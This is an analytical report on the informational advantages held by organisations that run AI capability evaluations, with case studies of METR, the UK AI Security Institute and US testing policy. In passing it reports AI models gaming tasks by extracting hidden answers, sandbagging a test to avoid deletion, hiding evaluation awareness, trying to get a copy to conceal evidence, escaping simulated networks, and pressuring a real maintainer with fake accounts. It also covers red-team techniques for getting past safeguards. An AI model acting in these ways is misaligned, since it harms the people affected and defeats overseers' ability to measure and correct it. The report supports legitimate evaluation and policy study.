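# Strategic intelligence advantages held by those who run AI capability evaluations

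## What an evaluation organiser sees that others do not

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, rather than what it usually does. Companies, government bodies, universities and non-profits run these tests on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some tests are sets of exam questions, while others put the model inside a simulated company network and tell it to break into the next machine. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what protections it needs, and governments use them to judge how AI is likely to develop.

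An organiser designs or runs an evaluation, contest or bounty and receives its results, while a developer is the company or laboratory that builds the model. One body can be both, and *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists the conflict of interest when AI companies assess their own models among the field's key challenges. By running the test, a separate organiser may gain an informational advantage, meaning knowledge that it has earlier or in more detail than others and that can improve its decisions. Showing that an organiser exploited such knowledge requires further evidence beyond showing that it had it.

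### One test, step by step

A pre-deployment test takes place before the developer releases the model. A useful example is the test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026), a research non-profit specialising in such work, described that June.

METR first signed a standard non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's legal and communications staff to approve the published account. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from contracts of this type. Under these contracts, the unreleased model, its outputs, anything the tester discovers with it and the contract terms are confidential, and the tester may use them only for the contracted work. At this point the developer knows the model, its own test scores and its release plans, while the organiser knows that a new model exists and has some idea of when it is due.

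Organisers take steps to keep what they know from outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives each main company and each pre-deployment exercise its own code name, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) gives unreleased models animal names such as "playful-panda" and warns staff that even confirming they don't have access to something reveals information.

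METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, which refuses fewer requests. Testers ask for such versions because a refusal hides whether the model could have done the task. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company. This was still black-box access, in which the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places grey-box access between the two, which includes information such as the probability a model assigns to each possible next word.

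Evaluators often have little time to test a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI's outside testers had at most two to three weeks. AISI's most thorough tier of testing, which includes full expert probing and sometimes trials on human volunteers, takes several weeks.

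The organiser then turns to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools, time and computing power. The methods AISI lists include rewording the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it further on the task, getting round its safeguards, and building software around it to supply tools and repeated attempts. To save time, the institute writes its experimental plan and a draft of the report before access opens. Developers often know more than the organiser about elicitation too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions guidance the company sends testers on getting the most out of its models.

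Organisers develop skills of their own, including red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. When AISI's red team tested GPT-5.5, it found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and it built software to apply the pattern repeatedly. Only the organiser knows about a method like this until it reports its findings.

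Scoring was the hardest part of the GPT-5.6 Sol test. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

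An outsider who had heard only "11 hours" would have known much less than the METR staff, who had the transcripts, although METR did not know the true figure either. METR relied on the long-run trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

The developer sees the report before the public does. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions and that both sides understood the review to cover only confidentiality. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Developer and organiser therefore both know what the published text leaves out, while readers have to rely on their account of it.

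Some of what an evaluation organiser learns stops being secret when the model is released, because anyone can then test the public version. The organiser's lead time is how long it knows a result before outsiders can learn it. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* dates METR's first access to GPT-5 to 10 July 2025, its preliminary results to 1 August and the model's release to 7 August. METR's lead time was therefore about six days for its preliminary findings and four weeks for anything its staff noticed on the first day. The lead may never end for results that depend on a model with reduced safeguards, since the public does not normally get that version.

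In nearly all of this, the developer knows the most, and the organiser's advantage is over everyone else, including rival companies, customers, investors and other governments. Occasionally, though, the organiser learns something before the developer does. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers during a routine hacking evaluation, and the institute found that models had reached beyond the simulated networks to real accounts and services on the internet. AISI told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved models from another laboratory, so AISI was also watching two competitors' products in the same test.

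### Six kinds of advantage

The most obvious advantage is lead time. An agency that learns that an unreleased model can break into a common type of server can start repairing its own servers before the release, while everyone else starts on release day.

An evaluation organiser sees details that are never published in full, such as results from a model with reduced safeguards or records of how the model failed. OpenAI shared incidents with METR, including attempts by a model to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reported these attempts, but its readers do not have the underlying records. Knowing which version of a model produced a score can also matter. Epoch AI, a research group, traced part of a public dispute about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to benchmark runs on an early internal version. That version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version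 Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger.

An organiser that tests models from several developers can compare them. AISI runs models from competing companies through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The comparison also included several OpenAI models. By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Any company can buy access to a competitor's released models, but it cannot ordinarily see unreleased ones. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally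 carry know-how from one to another.

Controlling a secret test gives an organiser knowledge of the test itself, as well as of the models that take it. Many organisers keep a held-out set of test questions hidden from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has long done this with face-recognition software, running every vendor's product on the same undisclosed images. Whoever holds the set knows exactly what earns a high score and could tell a favoured company. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that an operator who also sells access or consulting might shape a private benchmark to suit paying clients, a concern about incentives that is worth taking seriously even without a known case.

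Organisers also learn who is talented. If 200 people send reports to a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws, and five of them find the flaws that matter, the public may see a list of winners. The organiser sees every report with a name or handle on it, including ingenious attempts that narrowly failed, and could recruit any of the 200.

Finally, deciding what to publish or who passes gives an organiser leverage. Truong and colleagues observe that a place at the top of a leaderboard can bring a developer attention and investment, so whoever compiles the leaderboard has something developers want. Developers can also have leverage over the organiser. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI held the contractual veto. METR sent the companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week ahead as a notice and did not ask for approval, though each company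 could redact its own non-public information and could have withdrawn partway through.

Some of these advantages are the purpose of the test. A state that arranges early access to models wants warning, and AISI says its safeguard testing exists to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks, as well as to help developers strengthen their systems. Other advantages are by-products. METR does not test models to find out when they will be released, but it finds out anyway. Its confidentiality rules list forecasting on public prediction markets, on topics where staff may have inside knowledge, as an easy mistake to make. The rule shows that METR sees the temptation, but it is not evidence that anyone gave in to it.

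Whether a finding is the purpose of an evaluation or a by-product depends on who holds it. A security agency tests a model to learn how well it can hack, but for an employee of the agency who owns shares in the developer, the result is a by-product with financial value. Conflicts of interest arise most readily over by-products, because nobody planned for them when setting up the test.

### What early knowledge is worth

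In a hypothetical case, a government agency thinks there is a 5% chance that a forthcoming model will be able to break into hospital networks. Preparing the hospitals would cost 10 million and prevent all the damage. If the model has the ability and the hospitals are unprepared, the damage would be 100 million.

Without a test, the agency can either prepare regardless, at a cost of 10, or wait and face a 5% chance of a cost of 100, which averages 5. With a perfect test that reports in time, it prepares only in the 5% of cases where the ability is real, and the average cost falls to 0.5. Waiting is the cheaper option without a test, so the information is worth the difference between 5 and 0.5, which is 4.5.

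Suppose this test detects the ability in 80% of the cases where it exists and gives a false positive in 10% of the cases where it does not.

| Situation | Chance | Cost if it happens | Contribution to average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability exists, test detects it, agency prepares | 4% | 10 | 0.40 |
| Ability exists, test misses it, agency waits | 1% | 100 | 1.00 |
| No ability, false alarm, agency prepares | 9.5% | 10 | 0.95 |
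| No ability, no alarm, agency waits | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 2.35 |

The test is still worth 2.65, because it cuts the average cost from 5 to 2.35. About seven alarms in ten are false, but the agency is right to act on every alarm because each raises the chance of a real threat from 5% to about 30%, and preparing is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 10%. The test's value depends heavily on its accuracy. If it detected only half of the real threats, the average cost would rise to 3.70. If it gave false alarms in more than about 38% of cases without a threat, an alarm would no longer justify the expense of preparing, and the agency could ignore the test.

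The holder must also be able to act on the result. If the hospitals need a month and the result arrives six days before release, the average cost goes back to 5. The same happens if a contract bars the organiser from telling the hospitals anything. The same report could therefore be worth much less to a non-profit bound by a non-disclosure agreement than to a ministry with power over hospital budgets. Its value to an investor would be different again, because an investor profits only while others do not know, whereas a hospital is just as safe if everyone knows.

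### Understated ability and leaking questions

The 80% detection rate in the example is optimistic if elicitation is weak. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and got 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The model is old, but the problem persists. According to OpenAI's playbook, performance improved by up to 59% when AISI raised the computing budget in one of its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Mythos Preview was also still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish what a model is at least able to do, but not what else it might be able to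 do.

Evaluations can also overstate a model's capabilities. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but lowered this to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

A model that recognises it is being evaluated may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

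Models that recognise a test do not always underperform on it. Apollo Research set up a test in which GPT-5.5 understood that a high score might block its deployment. Its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of samples, but it still answered correctly almost every time. An organiser without access to the reasoning would see only the correct answers, miss the suspicion, and perhaps be confident for the wrong reason.

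Information also flows back to the developer. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the organiser has to send it the questions, which the company can log, as Truong and colleagues point out. The logged questions may then end up in training data, by design or by accident. A model that has seen a question in training may remember the answer instead of working it out. For example, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

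AISI asks for guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and OpenAI offers to retain no data "where needed". Such promises help, but an outside organiser has little means of checking them. Organisers also deliberately share some of what they know, because a developer cannot fix a weakness it is unaware of. AISI describes having to decide how much to share so that the company can fix the fault without learning the full testing method.

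## Britain's AI Security Institute: early access by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot demand a model or block a release. Even so, in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. That September, Anthropic released a successor without giving it to AISI first.

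### How the arrangement began

In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November during an international summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers also agreed to work together on testing.

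AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI is. It says a state body can bring national security expertise to this work. It expects independent tests to check companies' claims, help companies fix weaknesses, and keep governments prepared for new risks, so early warning was one of the institute's purposes from the beginning.

The institute's access to models grew slowly. Anthropic shared a model with it before the model's launch in June 2024, which Hersey (2024) called a rare move in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*. At that point, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were thought to have given the institute models. By October 2025, OpenAI was also describing a voluntary collaboration, Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar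 arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit.

The agreements cover more than finished models. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that the public never gets, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. AISI can measure a model closely, but it does not learn how companies train their best models, so it has less information than the developer for predicting the next one.

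In May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff, who came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The government had backed it with £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The £360 million is not an annual budget, so comparing the two figures overstates the gap, but AISI was clearly the larger body. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

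Those backgrounds create conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its valuation was possibly heading for $900 billion. Hogarth sold his stake after joining the institute. If he had kept it, much of his personal wealth would have depended on a company whose unreleased products the institute was testing.

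In February 2025, the same week it changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security", the British government made an agreement with Anthropic. According to Fortune (2025), the government would use the company's data about how people use Claude to adapt its workforce and innovation strategies. Wanting this help gives the government a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. There is no sign that this changed any test result, and AISI has published findings that were awkward for the company.

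### The evaluation of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published its evaluation of the model six days later.

The first part used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI sorts these into four levels of difficulty, from tasks for technically minded non-experts to expert tasks. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, using up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

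Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, but in a real attack an intruder must chain dozens of steps together across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulation in which Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. It begins with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. Mythos Preview reached the end in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but is little evidence of how reliably it can do so.

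Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI warned against treating this as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and was never properly tested on the industrial part.

The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks were easy targets. They had no human defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks without human help once it had a foothold inside. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

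In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that AISI had run the same hacking tests since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models like for like. AISI could therefore see how fast scores were rising, which a body that receives only one model could not. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.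 The first rate implies a nearly threefold increase in a year, and the second an almost sixfold one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Lead time was unusually long in this case because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, around two months later, with safeguards that diverted high-risk requests to a weaker model. Until then, AISI's publication was the best independent evidence available to most of the world.

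### What the government did with the findings

AISI published its scores and the limits of its tests. It also advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access to their systems, configure them securely and keep comprehensive logs. It referred them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the government's National Cyber Security Centre. None of this advice was new or specific to Mythos Preview, but the test results gave organisations a reason to follow it promptly.

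AISI keeps much of its other research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. According to The Star, it works with Britain's national security agencies to identify and prepare for threats, so the government has used AISI's knowledge to prepare. How the agencies used particular findings is not public, and any claim that they repaired their own systems first or used the findings offensively would be a guess.

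The British state knew early what Mythos Preview could do, but this did not give British banks, the institutions most in need of protection, the use of the model to protect themselves. On 16 April Anthropic's regional head said that the banks would get it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Six weeks after the model first caused concern, they still could not use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, says that Anthropic was willing but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration".

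### The European Union's legal powers

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, through its AI Office, legal powers over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying with the law, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

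The Commission could not enforce these powers until 2 August 2026, so they were no use in April. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is separate from the AI Office and has no powers under Article 92, negotiated with Anthropic instead. It began testing Mythos 5, the next model in the series, in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which doesn't mention a legal order.

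Even when in force, Article 92 is a poor substitute for AISI's agreements. The Act largely exempts research and testing that a developer does before putting a model on the European market, whereas AISI's advantage is that it sees models before anyone can buy them. A company that supplies a model only to American organisations could also argue that it has never put that model on the European market. In the case of Mythos 5.1, the Commission might reply that the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 shares the same underlying model, which is a reasonable but untested argument.

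The law lets the AI Office penalise a developer that refuses a request, whereas AISI can only ask again.

### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About a week later the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web, British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future.

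A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with developers, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving AISI out. Its launch announcement, quoted in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations". The company added that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. This suggested that Washington was involved, but American pressure was only a suspicion at that stage.

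Firmer evidence came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners. The United States thus wanted lead time over even a close ally.

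The request probably explains why Mythos 5.1 was missing, but this is not proven. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The senior official also said that reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra. American agencies may already have finished reviewing Astra, or OpenAI may not yet have received the request.

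The White House's request explains the facts better than retaliation for AISI's report on Mythos 5's misbehaviour during the July hacking tests. AISI had published that report four weeks before the launch, so retaliation is possible, but the press coverage contains no evidence of it.

The request also affected models that reached the public. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI before American testing. AISI could buy access like anyone else once the models were on sale, but it had lost the advantage of seeing them early.

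Weeks later, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give AISI models before release. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, according to Butcher. The Trump administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

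| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Tested; results published after six days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Tested by July | Tested with hacking safeguards switched off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | Reportedly none before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September | White House asked developers to wait for US tests |
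| Later models | From 11 October | Developers reportedly free to share again |

The last row records a permission to share models, which a developer can choose not to use. The October reports do not name any model that AISI later received.

### How dependable is voluntary access?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, said the withholding of Mythos 5.1 was "just the start" and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. It may therefore come to see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

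Developers gain from AISI's skill, so they have their own reasons to keep it involved. Anthropic says that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get round a model's safeguards, before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The weaknesses they found helped the company strengthen its defences. In May 2026 AISI's red team needed only about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. A company would much rather learn of such a failure from AISI before launch than have criminals exploit it afterwards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers AISI more capable overall than CAISI, so a review by CAISI alone might miss problems.

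Developers can also learn from AISI's tests how their own models behave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs in the July tests. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI published its own analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), on the same day, so both organisations learned from the same test records.

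The episode also shows why a developer might hesitate to give an outside tester a powerful model, despite the benefits. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice in hacking tests at the time, and had disabled the developer's hacking safeguards. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access in these tests and tightened its monitoring. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations.

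On balance, the reply explains why developers have cooperated for more than two years but does not answer McBride's point. The obstacle in September appears to have been the American government, which gains much less from AISI's help than Anthropic does and has more reason to want a head start. It is also unclear whether AISI's skill restored access, since the reports credit a minister's lobbying. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called American policy on access volatile in July, after Washington imposed and then lifted export restrictions on Anthropic's models. Britain had asked for an exemption and been refused, according to The Next Web.

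Without early access, AISI could still test public models, break their safeguards, and study open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held for a model like Mythos 5.1, Britain could study a comparable system about half a year late. That would be soon enough to track long-term trends, but by then an attacker could have downloaded the same system.

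Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A testing requirement would stop developers from selling untested models in Britain. It would be much less effective for a model that the US government wants to keep in the United States, because a British regulator has little power over a company that sells nothing in Britain.

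## The United States: from published tests to classified tests

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, to protect a head start that American agencies had only just organised. That May, CAISI, a small civilian unit, was testing unreleased models and publishing some of its results. By August the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and defends national security systems, was responsible for deciding which models were powerful enough to warrant early government access. The test used for that decision is classified, and by then CAISI had stopped publishing its results.

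### What CAISI could see by May 2026

The Biden administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it. The unit looked set to turn from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Department of Commerce told CAISI to run evaluations with other agencies, including the intelligence community, and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI therefore had to judge American models while also taking their makers' side abroad.

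On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms, so five developers had now agreed to let it test models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. CAISI has advance knowledge of those models for as long as their developers withhold them, and each developer's competitors would want that knowledge.

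Developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government could take part and regularly gave feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. Security officials could therefore learn about unreleased models well before the summer's changes, which mostly affected who makes the decisions and how much the public hears.

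CAISI's leadership was unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns started as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. That motive is separate from the ordinary concern about such an appointment, which is that the director sees the unreleased models of former rivals. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head.

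CAISI was also poorly funded. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. That is little more than a sixth of AISI's funding. CAISI still had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally required to listen to it.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

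Officials reportedly disagreed about the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the order was a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Some officials believed the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

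Under clause (a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The process does not measure other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its model scored.

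The same clause gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Read strictly, the phrase refers to the choice of threshold. Commentators generally take it to include deciding whether each model meets that threshold, which would give one official both powers.

Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework in which a developer can first ask the government whether a model under development is covered. By asking, the developer reveals that the model exists and that it might be unusually good at hacking.

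The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period precedes the release to partners, which can come long before the public release, although news reports often shorten it to 30 days before release. Under this rule, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview in early March, some three months before the public had anything like it.

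An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

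Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. A limit on use could, for example, forbid an agency from running a test copy in a real intelligence operation, but the order contains no such rule. It leaves all these terms to the framework, which the government has not published. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need some other legal ground for a claim, such as a contract.

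Under the last part of clause (b), developers "collaborate" with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access. The purpose is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but the selection also determines which companies can use a powerful model before their competitors.

Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or any requirement to get permission before releasing a model. The clause does not stop the government from using powers it already has under other laws.

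Section 2 sets out how the government should use early knowledge. The Treasury must work with the NSA, CISA and industry to form a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, that finds and confirms software flaws and gets the most urgent ones repaired first. Another clause requires officials to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the clearinghouse works, the government can act on the warnings it receives.

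### The halt to publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The move to classified tests lengthened the government's lead over outsiders. When CAISI published a report, outsiders learned at least part of what it knew. Without reports, the detailed results stay with the government and the developer, even after the model goes on sale. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. But AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview without giving attackers instructions, so an evaluator can release results while keeping its methods secret.

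On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited CAISI's reports on Chinese models as a public service.

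The halt also makes CAISI harder to judge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or its findings may have stayed private.

### Two interrupted launches

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice the controls took both models off the market for Americans too.

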